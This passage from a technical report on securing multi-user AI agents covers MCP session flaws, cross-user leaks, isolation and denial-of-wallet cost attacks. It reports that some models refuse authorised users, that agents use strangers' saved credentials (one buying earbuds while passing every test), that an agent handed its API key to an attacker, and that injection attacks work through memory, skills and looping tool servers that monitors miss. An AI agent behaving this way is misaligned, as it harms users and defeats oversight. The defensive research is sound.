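The maintainers present handles as an improvement on sessions, partly because they are easier to run. The model can also see a handle, so it can use it with several tools, reason about it and pass it to another step of the task. Handles are saved with the conversation, so the agent can find the same basket after a restart or on another device. Almost no clients could resume a session like this.

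Critics object that the new design leaves more security work to individual developers. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) summarises a report by the security company Akamai, which warned that attackers could take over workflows by manipulating state held by the client. Akamai also warned that attackers could insert extra fields into `_meta` to gain privileges on a server that trusts what the client sends. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that a prompt injection hidden in a ticket could let an attacker obtain a working handle without ever accessing the server.

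Kale's warning is correct for a server that looks up state by the handle alone. If the server also checks the user, a stolen handle is useless without the victim's access token, which is why Kale recommends checking handles on every request. The same check protects against planted handles, which an attacker chooses and gets the agent to use. Without the check, the agent might put its user's data into a basket that the attacker can open. The check can't stop an injected instruction from making the trainee's agent misuse her own basket, but sessions couldn't stop that either.

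The old protection was also weaker than the critics imply. Alexander argues that making handles more visible increases exposure but doesn't create a new kind of vulnerability, and points out that the Python SDK at the time still accepted a session identifier from any authenticated user.

But the critics have a good point that handles leave more work to individual developers. The SDK's maintainers could fix the session flaw in one release for everyone who upgraded. They can't do the same for handles, because MCP has no special type for them. The SDK treats `basket_id` as an ordinary string, so each developer has to write the check for every tool that takes a handle. The lack of sessions also led the maintainers to remove the command for listing jobs from MCP's extension for long-running jobs, because they saw no safe way to limit the list to the right caller.

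For servers that authenticate their users, the change seems worthwhile, since the check is simple and state no longer depends on how a particular client defines a session. The case is weaker for servers without authentication, because their key used to travel in a header that the model couldn't read and now sits in the model's context, where a prompt injection can reach it. How much this matters in practice depends on how many developers write the check, which the survey of 1,000 servers didn't measure.

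### Replies to the wrong client

A server can look up the right data for the right user and still send it to somebody else. GitHub's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), an advisory published in February, describes how this could happen with MCP's official TypeScript SDK. The SDK uses an object called a transport to match replies to connections. Some developers created one transport and used it for all their clients, which had the following effect:

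1. The trainee's client sends a request with the number 4. The transport records that reply 4 should go to the trainee's connection.
2. Before the server has finished, a manager's client sends a request that is also number 4. The transport overwrites its record, so reply 4 should now go to the manager's connection.
3. The server finishes the trainee's search and sends her results to the manager.

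Such collisions were likely because the SDK's clients all number their requests from zero. No attacker was necessary, and both people had valid access tokens. Looking up the user and the handle together wouldn't have helped, because the error occurred after the lookup.

A related fault arose when developers connected one server object to several clients. Progress messages and questions meant for one user could then go to another. Both faults were most common in deployments that already ran without sessions, so removing sessions from the protocol doesn't by itself keep users apart. Servers with a single client, such as those on a developer's own machine, were safe.

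The flaws affected versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3. If a developer reuses either object unsafely, version 1.26.0 stops with an error instead of silently leaking data. Software built on the SDK was also affected. GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026) lists the package mcp-handler, which accepted the faulty versions until its own release 1.1.0. The beta of the SDK's second version that Vaswani used creates a new server object for each request, so developers no longer have to do so themselves.

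These advisories describe what could go wrong and don't report that anyone lost data. The best-known incident on a live service involved Asana, which makes project-management software. Asana released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 and discovered on 4 June that a bug might have let users see other organisations' data. Its notice to customers, quoted by the security firm UpGuard (2025), said the bug "could have potentially exposed certain information from your Asana domain" to other users of the server. The bug could have exposed projects, teams, tasks and other Asana objects, within the permissions of the person using the MCP server. According to UpGuard, any customer with at least one user of the server was potentially affected.

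The bug had apparently been there since the launch, so the data was exposed for about five weeks. Asana said it took the server down as soon as it found the problem, and it fixed the code before bringing the server back on 17 June. It did not notify customers until 16 June, 12 days after the discovery. Until that evening, its public status page described the outage only as maintenance, according to the copy in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025).

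SANS NewsBites reports that Asana reset every connection to the server, so customers had to reconnect manually. Asana also offered them logs of their users' activity and asked them to delete any data that belonged to someone else. It said there had been no hack, and UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another organisation's data.

In its notice, Asana said only that the cause was a bug in its code, and it promised a fuller report to customers who asked. The server may have looked up the wrong organisation's data, skipped a permission check or sent a correct reply to the wrong client, and each of these faults would need a different fix.

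## Separating context, memory and workspaces

Even if a tool server checks every request correctly, the agent can still mix up its users because the agent keeps its own state. This state can include a shared conversation history, notes saved during another user's session, and files left over from another user's job.

| Layer | What isolation requires | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The host includes only text that the current user may see | Several people's messages share one list, and the model decides what to tell whom |
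| Long-term memory | The host retrieves only the user's own notes and those the team has chosen to share | A search of a common store returns a colleague's notes |
| Files and processes | Each user has a workspace that other users' tool calls can't reach | Tools working for different people run in the same folders under the same account |
| Messages between agents | Each agent receives only the data it needs for its part of the task | One agent forwards everything it knows to another |

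### Conversations with several people

Most chat formats have a single role for the user, so a host that serves a group puts everyone's messages under that role, with a name attached to each. The model has to work out from the text who is asking and what that person is allowed to know. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 26 models do this.

In the access-control test, the model has a confidential resource, such as a salary database, in its context and must guard it. An HR director is allowed to ask for the total spent on salaries, but an engineer is not. For up to ten rounds, simulated users make legitimate requests or try to get the data by falsely claiming permission, applying pressure or playing a role. The privacy score measures how well the model keeps the data from unauthorised users, and the utility score measures how well it serves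 authorised ones.

| Model | Privacy (out of 100) | Utility (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

The two GPT models protected the data partly by refusing people who were entitled to it. GLM-5.3 did well on both measures, so the trade-off can be avoided, but few companies would accept a privacy score of 98.1 in a payroll system.

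Several models also got worse at protecting privacy as the conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell from 98.6 on its first reply to 77.8 on its last, and by then it had leaked something in 36% of conversations. A test with one question per conversation would have missed most of this.

A model's privacy score can depend on who else is present, which makes its behavior hard to rely on as a privacy boundary. When the researchers removed the other users and left GPT-5.2 alone with the attacker, its score fell from a perfect 100 to 68.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 78.3 to 89.6 after the same change.

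The host can avoid the problem by checking permissions before it puts salary data into the context. Yang, Zhu and colleagues recommend authorisation checks outside the model, although they didn't test one in this scenario.

### Passwords from somebody else's session

An agent with long-term memory saves notes during one session and searches them in later ones. It searches for notes that resemble the current task, and the best match may be a colleague's note. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a set of experiments with synthetic users that traced leaks between users to this kind of search. Each of three measures stopped the leaks on its own: keeping a separate store for each user, filtering notes by their recorded owner, and checking the owner of each result before adding it to the context.

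So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, examined what happens without such protection when the notes contain passwords. They used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which an agent can log in to invented users' accounts and change them. They separated three events that other studies often run together:

P(harm) = P(exposure) × P(misuse, given exposure) × P(change, given misuse)

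Exposure means another user's credential reaches the context. Misuse means the agent acts in that user's account, and change means the account is different afterwards. The formula is exact in AppWorld because nobody there can alter an account without logging in. The formula does not count the harm done by reading someone's mail without changing the account.

The shared store held 763 past logins from 99 users, and the agent received the five best-matching notes for each task. For 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required, those notes included another user's credential. That share ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% across 54 ways of writing and searching the notes, and only dividing the store by user brought it to zero.

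However, agents seldom acted on what they found. DeepSeek Flash used another person's account in none of 60 runs when the notes described earlier tasks, and in three of 60 when the notes were worded as facts about the current user. Measuring only exposure would have greatly overestimated the harm.

To find out when agents do misuse a credential, the researchers built a deliberately dangerous case. They took an accurate memory and replaced the user's own credential for one app with another user's valid one. They then kept the credential the same and varied only the wording:

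- A plain record gave the username and password under a heading that invited the agent to log in with them.
- A tagged record added the account owner's name at the end of the line, with or without a warning that some earlier sessions were for other users.
- A session note said "Earlier session: logged into Gmail" and gave the same details.
- A named session note began "Earlier session for Norman Smith" instead.

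The table gives the number of runs, out of 35, in which the agent acted in the other person's account.

| Model | Plain record | Tagged record | Tagged record with warning | Session note | Named session note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 31 | 23 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 28 | 16 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 15 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
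| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 28 | 23 | 18 | 0 |

With the plain record, 31 of DeepSeek Flash's 35 runs involved misuse, and in 10 of those it changed the other person's account. Exposure was certain by design, so the formula gives a chance of harm of 1 × 31/35 × 10/31, or 29%.

The two kinds of session note differ only in whether they include names. Across 305 paired runs, including those from an earlier set of tasks, adding names reduced misuse from 92 runs to 1. Names worked equally well when the usernames were phone numbers, so the models weren't just matching names to email addresses.

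Ordinary monitoring could easily miss this kind of misuse. In one run, DeepSeek Flash ignored an owner tag and bought $230 earbuds with a stranger's saved card. The run passed all nine of the benchmark's tests. In total, 29 runs by three of the models passed the official check while using somebody else's account.

The high rates come from a memory that held only one credential, which was not the user's own. When the researchers added the user's own credential beside it, misuse fell from 31 runs to one for DeepSeek Flash and none for Claude Sonnet 5. In a smaller test on a different benchmark, where the agent had to authenticate customers before acting, shared notes made no difference.

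Naming a credential's owner helps only if the name is correct. When session notes wrongly named the current user as the owner, DeepSeek Flash misused the credential in 13 of 35 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 19 of 35. The host should therefore take the owner's name from the authenticated session rather than let a model guess it. A team with a credential broker can keep passwords out of memory altogether.

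### Habits that spread between users

Shared memory can cause harm even if it contains nothing confidential. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, studied how one user's reasonable instruction can spoil another user's answer. Their main example has three steps:

1. One user asks how many patients there were last year. The agent counts the calendar year and correctly answers zero.
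2. A second user asks the same question but specifies the past 12 months. The agent correctly answers two and stores the exchange.
3. A third user asks the original question. The agent applies the second user's definition and wrongly answers two.

The researchers tested two shared agents that ran on GPT-4o. One writes code to query hospital databases and saves each question with its solution. The other works in a simulated Slack workspace, where the full conversation history stays visible across users. The researchers wrote 34 instructions that made sense for one user and paired each with up to three related tasks that the agent normally got right.

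They also tried having a model rewrite each exchange before the agent stores it. The rewrite is meant to keep facts and useful steps and remove personal preferences and local rules.

| Data | Results changed by another user's instruction | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Slack workspace | 57% | 6% |
| eICU hospital database | 71% | 33% |
| MIMIC-III hospital database | 60% | 41% |

Cleaning worked well for Slack because the agent had stored only conversation. With the hospital data, cleaning removed the rule from the text, but the agent reused saved code that still rounded a cost or filtered a date in the old way. The agent relied on saved code more often with MIMIC-III because that dataset has a more complex structure.

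Most of these errors give no warning. Without cleaning, 98% of the failures on the eICU data were confident wrong answers, and in the other 2% the agent gave no answer.

The rates are a poor estimate of how often a real team would have this problem, because the researchers designed the instructions to cause trouble and chose later tasks related to them. GPT-4o is also an old model. A newer one may detect more of the conflicts, but it can't recover a condition that nobody saved with the code.

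An attacker can exploit the same persistence. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) describes attacks that leave hostile text in an agent's session context, memory or reusable skills, where a later, unrelated request triggers it. A filter that inspects only the later request and its tool results misses the attack. Reusable skills were the most vulnerable, which fits the finding that saved code is harder to clean than conversation.

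### Messages between agents

Some systems divide a task between a coordinating agent and one or more workers. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent, then gave the user an appointment confirmation containing no private data.

The benchmark has 1,000 invented tasks from healthcare, finance, law and business. A typical task gives the agents 29 sensitive fields but requires only three. Any other field that appears in the final answer, a message between agents or shared memory counts as a leak. Five models attempted each task, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with a worker. This produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

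| Where the data appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final answer, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Memory shared by the two agents | 46.7% |

Using two agents made the final answer safer but exposed more data behind it. In 41.7% of all two-agent runs, the answer was clean and an internal channel leaked. The abstract presents this figure as the share of violations that an audit of final answers would miss, which understates the problem. Data leaked somewhere in 68.9% of runs, so the audit would miss

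41.7 ÷ 68.9 ≈ 61% of the runs with a leak.

A leak in this benchmark means oversharing, even if the message never reaches anyone unauthorised. Deliberate attacks hardly affected the leak rate, which was 69.3% without an attacker and 66.3% with the strongest one. Oversharing becomes dangerous when the two agents work for different people, or when colleagues can read the logs. Rates ranged from 28.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% for Mistral Large. The models all date from 2024, so current rates may be quite different.

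Agents that share a single model call are even less separate. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes a system where one call chose actions for two robots. An injection that only one robot had observed affected the other in three of five runs. Separate calls stopped the spread, but each robot still followed injections in its own observations. Five runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that an injection can spread between agents through a shared call.

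### Workspaces, containers and virtual machines

An operating system gives each program its own memory, so one program can't read another's. Pirch and colleagues looked for similar protection in four open-source agents. OpenClaw is a popular general assistant, IronClaw is designed with security as the priority, and Nanobot is designed to have minimal code. NemoClaw, from the chip company Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a container. None of the four isolates tasks from one another, because successive tool calls share one context.

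The researchers then tried each of 16 attacks up to three times on every agent. Some used a malicious skill, and others came from a person with permission to message the agent.

| Attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read another user's data | Worked | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| Change another user's data | Worked | Worked | Failed | Worked |
| Send unauthorised messages | Worked | Worked | Worked | Worked |
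| Overwrite the agent's own code | Worked | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Collect stored credentials | Worked | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Successful attacks, out of those that applied | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

The main tests used one open-weight model. In a repeat on IronClaw with GPT-5.5, the attempt to read another user's data did not succeed within the test's token budget. A stronger model can evidently make the attack harder, but IronClaw itself still had no barrier against it.

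NemoClaw runs the agent in a container. It builds the agent's configuration into the container image, makes some folders read-only, prevents the agent from accessing credentials directly and filters network traffic. These measures stopped attacks on the agent's code, configuration and credentials. But one user could still read and alter another's data, because the agent serves all its users from the same container.

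A container is a group of processes to which the operating system gives a restricted view of the machine's files, network and other processes. All containers on a machine share the operating system's kernel, its core, so a flaw in the kernel may let hostile code escape. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware, so code that takes over that kernel still has to break through the simulation software. Small virtual machines, stripped down to run a single job, make this practical for individual workspaces, though they usually need more memory than containers and start more slowly. The stronger isolation seems worth the extra memory and startup time when an agent runs code from strangers, but a container may be enough for a few tools that the team wrote itself.

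Even a strong boundary around an agent doesn't protect users from each other if they are all inside it. Pirch and colleagues ran each of the four agents in its own virtual machine, but in all four, one user could still read another's data because both users shared the machine. They suggest that the host keep a separate session store and tool workspace for each user. They also restored each machine to a clean snapshot before every test so that nothing from one run could affect the next. A team could do the same between users' jobs.

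### Why instructions are weaker than separate storage

A host can store each user's data separately and have ordinary software select the current user's data before the model reads anything, so the model never receives another user's data. If the host instead only tells the model not to use one person's data for another, the model has to make the right judgement every time, and an attacker can keep trying.

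So and colleagues added an instruction to use a stored credential only if it belonged to the current user. With plain records, the instruction reduced misuse from 31 to 13 of 35 runs for DeepSeek Flash, from 28 to 18 for GPT-5.4 and from 31 to 25 for Claude Sonnet 5. Dividing the store by user would have left the agents no other users' credentials to misuse.

El Yagoubi and colleagues found that a privacy instruction reduced leaks in final answers from 48% to 19%, but leaks in internal channels only from 31% to 29%. In a separate test with 120 tasks, software that removed unneeded fields from internal messages and memory cut leaks there from 31.5% to 2.4%.

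The owner names are a partial counterexample, because they nearly eliminated misuse even though they are also text that the model could ignore. The comparison with the added instruction is not quite fair, since the named session notes used a format that already lowered misuse for most models. But when the researchers put the owner's name at the start of an ordinary record, misuse still fell to 4 runs for DeepSeek Flash and 3 for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 13 and 25 with the instruction. This suggests that a fact placed next to the data helps more than a general rule.

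Even with names, the model still selects which account to use, and a false claim can change its selection. When the prompt included an unverified statement that pointed the agent to a named person's account, DeepSeek Flash used that account in nine of ten runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in eight of ten.

Separate storage can also fail if a bug selects the wrong person's data, as may have happened at Asana. But a developer can read and directly test the line of code that selects the user, which is much easier than predicting how a model will behave over ten rounds of persuasion. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, similarly suggests that divided memory and separate privileges may be more durable than prompt filtering. Labels are most useful for information that a team shares on purpose.

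### What separation costs

A team assistant is useful partly because it remembers what other people told it. If a colleague solved a customer's problem last month, a trainee's agent should be able to find the solution, and strict separation would hide it.

Filtering can also remove information that agents need. When So and colleagues used a model to filter out notes that didn't belong to the current user, misuse stopped, but memory was empty for 44 to 48 of 60 tasks. This did little harm in AppWorld, where an agent can always look up the user's password, but a real agent may have no other source for the missing information. The software filter in *AgentLeak* reduced task success from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly in tasks where the agents legitimately needed to share data.

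Sharing a conversation among several people can also make an agent less successful at its task. Yang, Zhu and colleagues asked agents to arrange meetings for several people. When one organiser spoke for everyone, using all their calendars, success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points for each of the four models tested. The agent had the same information as before but no longer had to keep track of several speakers. It may therefore be possible to pool people's information without putting them all in one conversation.

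A sensible compromise is to make memory private by default and add a team store for things people choose to share. Personal preferences would stay private, while the solution to a customer's problem could go into the team store, labelled with its author, its purpose and when it applies. Yang, Li and colleagues propose such labels and a check before the agent reuses anything for a different user, but they haven't tested the labels or the check. They also suggest that the agent write new code from a cleaned description instead of reusing the old code. This uses more tokens each time, but it would keep one analyst's rounding rule out of a colleague's report.

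## How costs build up and how they are limited

The host sends the whole message list to the model again on every pass, so each message adds to the cost of every later pass. A long task can therefore cost much more than its number of steps suggests.

### The price of a long loop

Suppose the context starts with *s* text tokens and each step adds *t* more, counting both the model's tool call and the result. The first call to the model reads *s* text tokens, the second reads *s* + *t*, and call number *n* reads *s* + (*n* − 1)*t*. Adding them up gives

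total input = *ns* + *tn*(*n* − 1)/2

With *s* = 5,000 and *t* = 2,000, 20 calls read 480,000 text tokens and 40 calls read 1,760,000. Doubling the number of calls multiplies the input by 3.7, because the second term grows with the square of *n*. Call 40 alone reads 83,000 text tokens, nearly 17 times as many as call 1.

Prompt caching makes resending the same context cheaper. The provider keeps a processed copy of the start of the context and charges less when the next call begins with exactly the same text. In the ideal case, the team pays the full rate for each text token once and the cached rate every time after that.

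Prices differ between models and change often, so this example uses invented round numbers: $2 per million text tokens of input, $0.20 per million for cached input, $10 per million for output, and $0.01 per search. The model writes 400 text tokens in each call, and each call leads to one search.

| | 20 calls | 40 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Input without caching | $0.96 | $3.52 |
| Input with caching | $0.17 | $0.50 |
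| Output | $0.08 | $0.16 |
| Searches | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Total without caching | $1.24 | $4.08 |
| Total with caching | $0.45 | $1.06 |

Caching cuts the cost of the longer run by about three quarters. Real savings may be smaller, because some providers charge extra to store the cached copy, and it can expire while the agent waits for a slow tool. With caching, searches make up more than a third of the longer run's cost, so a limit that counts only text tokens would leave out that share.

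Sub-agents add to the number of calls. In a description of its cost-control system TokenOps, Microsoft estimates the calls in a run by multiplying the depth of the loop by the number of sub-agents working in parallel. Splitting a task can save money if each sub-agent starts with a fresh context. Two sub-agents that each make 20 calls read a total of 960,000 text tokens, while one agent that makes 40 calls reads 1,760,000. But ten sub-agents that each make 20 calls read a total of 4.8 million.

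### Why bills run away

Denial of wallet is an attack that harms its victim by running up charges. FINOS's *Denial of Wallet via token-expensive or unthrottled agentic calls*, an entry in a risk catalogue for the financial industry, also applies the term to unintended, badly controlled loops. Runaway bills have three main causes.

| Cause | Where the calls come from | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
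| Faulty loop | The team's own agent, in one run | Limits on the run |
| Hostile tool server | The team's own agent, in one run | Limits on the run, and disconnecting the server |
| Stolen key | The thief's own software, outside any run | A limit on the key at the provider, and revoking the key |

A faulty loop can start with a poor search result. The agent searches again, gets another poor result and tries once more. Microsoft points out that no single call in such a run looks wrong, even after several hundred of them. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) found in *Overthinking Loops in Agents* that models also sometimes got into long loops on very difficult programming problems, even when none of their tools were malicious.

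### Tool servers that cause loops

Lee and colleagues mainly studied loops that a tool server is designed to cause. They wrote 14 malicious tools, spread over three MCP servers, and offered them to agents alongside ordinary ones. Some of the tools made the agent repeat text, some sent it back to an earlier stage of a checking procedure, and others gave it side tasks. Each request looked like a plausible call for thoroughness, but together they made the agent loop.

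The researchers tested two kinds of agent. One was Qwen-Code, a coding assistant in real use, which had 44 ordinary tools. They gave it seven programming problems that every model in the test could solve without the extra servers. They ran the agent on these problems five times with the malicious tools and five times without them as a baseline.

| Model | Text tokens, ordinary tools | Text tokens, malicious tools added | Increase in text tokens | Increase in running time |
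|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 | 10.9× | 2.6× |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million | 142.4× | 27.5× |
| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million | 22.4× | 9.5× |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million | 5.5× | 7.1× |
| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million | 101.3× | 10.4× |

The researchers had to stop some runs that had used up their computing budget and produced nothing. On one problem, GLM-4.6 used 971 times as many text tokens as usual.

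The other agent was a simpler, general-purpose one that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, with 100 randomly chosen tools for each question. The malicious tools multiplied its text token use by 1.04 to 14.59. On a test of graduate-level science questions, MiniMax-M2 used 10.8 times as many text tokens, but its accuracy fell only from 56.9% to 53.3%. A team that monitored only answer quality could easily miss such an attack. On a programming test, GLM-4.7's accuracy fell from 40.9% to 9.2%, which users would surely notice.

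These multipliers depend on the limits the researchers set. A session could have up to 1,000 turns, with tool calls up to 20 deep in each turn, and stricter limits would have stopped the worst runs earlier. The bill may also grow less than the number of tokens, because much of the extra input is repeated text that the provider might charge for at the cached rate. Lee and colleagues tested only open-weight models, because making a commercial service loop might have broken its terms of use. Commercial models may do better or worse.

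The malicious tools were crude, and many of the runs visibly failed. Lee and colleagues contrast them with a concurrent attack in which the server's owner optimises its replies to cost as much as possible, while the agent still gets the correct result at the end. That attack used an automated search to adjust the server's wording, and it was tested with six open-weight models on two tool-use benchmarks.

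This attack worked in 76 to 96% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. Tasks that normally took between 87 and 1,298 text tokens took between 57,255 and 90,298. The cost per task rose by up to 658 times, with the largest increase in the task set with the smallest baseline, where 87 text tokens became 57,255. At the invented output price of $10 per million tokens, 57,255 text tokens cost 57 cents, so an attacker needs many tasks, or an agent that runs all day, to do serious damage. The tests used simulated tools and simple tasks that needed only one tool, so the multipliers may not apply to longer jobs.

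For a team that runs models on its own hardware, the attack would slow down other work. Other tasks on the same machine ran at about half their normal speed because the long conversations filled the memory that the model needs for its context.

### Why a limit on each reply isn't enough

Most providers let developers set a maximum reply length, which limits attacks that make the model write one enormous answer. In the tests of the optimised attack, this limit kept an older attack of that kind from exceeding about 13,000 text tokens. The optimised attack spread its output over several tool calls, so it could stay under the limit each time and still use several times as many tokens in total.

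In the formula for the input bill, a limit on reply length restricts part of *t*, the text that each step adds, but not *n*, the number of steps. Even if every step adds only 2,000 text tokens, a run of 100 calls still reads 10.4 million tokens.

Lee and colleagues tested a defence meant to shorten each reply by preventing the model from writing words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often introduce a second round of thinking. On the programming test, the malicious tools still increased GLM-4.7's use of text tokens by 13.4 times with the defence, compared with 14.6 times without it. For DeepSeek-V3.2 on a mathematics test, the increase was larger with the defence (15.4 times) than without it (9 times). The defence shortens the thinking within a step, but the extra tokens came from the number of steps.

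Detection did little better against the optimised attack. A filter that looks for unnatural text let the server's messages through, because they read like ordinary tool documentation. Models that reviewed the conversation for suspicious or unsafe behaviour flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. This isn't surprising, since two of the three models were trained to recognise unsafe content, and the conversations contained none.

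Limits on the text tokens or tool calls in a whole session capped the cost of the attack but didn't stop it, and the attack tended to use up whatever the limit allowed. That may be good enough for the team paying the bill, because with a $2 limit the attack costs at most $2 per run, and someone can find the responsible server later.

### Bills from stolen keys

Security firms call the theft of access to models LLMjacking. The thieves usually want to resell the access, and the owner's bill is a side effect, so LLMjacking isn't strictly a denial-of-wallet attack.

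Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, summarises a report from Mandiant, Google's security incident response unit, which had dealt with several such thefts that year at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. In some of them, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day, and at some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone revoked the thief's access. According to Muncaster, some groups now specialise in getting into accounts while others run the services that resell the access.

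The best-documented case of 2026 is a theft that began in March. The victim, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, published an account of it. One of its researchers was running agents on a personal rented server, behind a login page. A fault in the web application, which AI had largely written, silently turned the login off, so anyone could reach the agents for several days. An attacker found the site and asked an agent for its API key, and the agent revealed it.

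Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the key for about $600,000 worth of model access, an average of more than $28,000 a day. METR paid nothing because the model's developer had given it the credits. METR believes the attacker obtained no sensitive information.

METR gives several reasons why it overlooked $600,000 of usage. Its own experiments use huge numbers of text tokens, so heavy use looked normal, and its staff were used to seeing unexplained rate-limit errors. Its internal dashboard didn't show all users the requests that the provider had refused for exceeding those limits. Because the credits were free, METR also received no bill that could have alerted it. At the time, keys of that type couldn't be given a spending limit.

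METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where possible, started monitoring them for unusual use, and shortened the lifetime of its credentials. It also clarified its rules against putting credentials on machines it doesn't control. An alert based on the normal use of that one key would probably have caught the theft sooner, though METR's own use varies so much that it's hard to say what normal use would have been.

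Small companies are more exposed because nobody gives them free credits. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup* describes a three-developer company in Mexico that usually spent about $180 a month on Google's services. In two days in February 2026, somebody used the company's API key to run up $82,314 in charges, mostly for Google's Gemini models. This account relies on a post by one of the developers, but the amount is well within the range that Mandiant reported.

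### Charging each call to a run and a user

If the support team's bill doubles, the team first needs to know where the money went. A provider's bill typically shows the total for each key. If the agent uses one key for the whole team, the team can't tell from the bill whether a trainee's search got stuck in a loop, a tool server caused a loop, or someone stole the key.

Microsoft recommends giving each run an identifier and passing it along with every call, including calls made by sub-agents in other processes or on other machines. A small piece of software around the model client records each call in a shared ledger, together with the run, the agent and the step. The team can then read the cost of a run as a tree, from the whole task down to a single call. For example, the records for our support agent might look like this:

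| Run | User | Agent | Step | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 318 | Trainee | Ticket search | 1 | $0.02 |
| 318 | Trainee | Ticket search | 2 | $0.02 |
| 318 | Trainee | Summary | 3 | $0.05 |
| 319 | Manager | Ticket search | 1 | $0.02 |

The user's name should come from the authenticated session, as with the labels on memories. Paid tools need to be in the ledger too. If the ticketing service charges for searches, recording only model calls would greatly understate a run's cost.

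The ledger also helps reveal a stolen key. A thief's requests don't pass through the team's software, so they appear on the provider's bill but not in the ledger. If the ledger accounts for $40 of a day's spending and the provider reports $900, either the records are wrong or somebody else is using the key. The team can't detect this difference until the provider updates its billing data, and the ledger can't block requests that bypass the team's software, so stopping them requires a limit at the provider.

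### Limits on steps, time and money

A limit on steps is the simplest to set, and many toolkits for building agents include one. It ends a loop without anyone having to work out why the agent is looping. But steps differ greatly in cost, like the first and fortieth calls in the example above, and some legitimate tasks need three searches while others need 30. A limit high enough for the longest legitimate task lets a loop in a short task run for many steps before it is stopped.

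Time is an even rougher guide to cost. In the Qwen-Code tests, Lee and colleagues found that GLM-4.6 used 33.8 million text tokens in about 15 minutes, while DeepSeek-V3.2 used 1.5 million in 26 minutes. A time limit is still useful for stopping a run that hangs while waiting for a tool, particularly if the team is paying for a virtual machine by the minute.

A limit on money measures what the team actually cares about. Microsoft's system checks the budget before each call. It estimates the most the call could cost, using the length of the context and the maximum length of the reply:

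worst case = input text tokens × input price + maximum output text tokens × output price

Call 40 reads 83,000 text tokens, which cost $0.166 at the invented rates without caching. If the developer limits the reply to 2,000 tokens, it adds at most $0.02, so the call can cost at most about 19 cents. If the run has only 15 cents left, the software can block the call before the team owes anything for it. Without a limit on the reply, the worst case is much higher or unknown.

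The software tries gentler measures before it stops a run. When a run has used about 80% of its budget, the software can switch to a cheaper model or shorten the prompt. It can also store an oversized tool result elsewhere and give the model a reference to it. This reduces *t*, and halving *t* in the 40-call example would cut the input from 1,760,000 text tokens to 980,000. If the agent keeps repeating an action and getting the same result, the software adds a correction to the context and ends the run if that doesn't help.

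A check for exact repetition may miss the loops that malicious tools create, because these loops go through several different steps before returning to the start. In most of the comparisons by Lee and colleagues, adding ordinary tools to the malicious ones kept the cost as high or raised it. They suspect that ordinary calls between the malicious ones make the pattern less regular. A budget still works if this check fails, because it doesn't depend on detecting the pattern.

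Microsoft makes all of these decisions with fixed rules rather than models. This seems sensible, because tool output that has just led a model to conclude that another round of checks is needed may also lead it to conclude that the round is worth paying for.

Microsoft tested the system by comparing 27 runs with and without it. The average cost fell from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and the share of runs that finished within their spending cap rose from 67% to 96%. The test was small, and Microsoft was testing its own system. More runs should also be expected to stay under the cap, since the system steers them away from it. Neither measure shows whether the cheaper runs gave equally good answers, and Microsoft acknowledges that the system can't determine whether an answer is correct.

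### Why a monthly cap acts too late

A monthly spending cap at the provider is often the only limit a small team has, and it is the one that should stop someone using a stolen API key. But the whole month's budget can still be spent in an hour, and spending may pass the cap before the provider has counted it.

Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* states that its caps on project spending have a delay of about ten minutes, and that customers must pay for anything they go over in that time. Google Cloud therefore advises customers to set the cap slightly below their true limit. How far below depends on the speed of spending, since

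overspend = spending rate × delay

| Spending rate | Overspend with a 10-minute delay | Overspend with a 10-hour delay |
|---|---|---|
| $180 a month, the Mexican company's usual spending | 4 cents | $2.50 |
| $100,000 a day, as in some of Mandiant's cases | $694 | $41,667 |
| $1,000 a minute | $10,000 | $600,000 |

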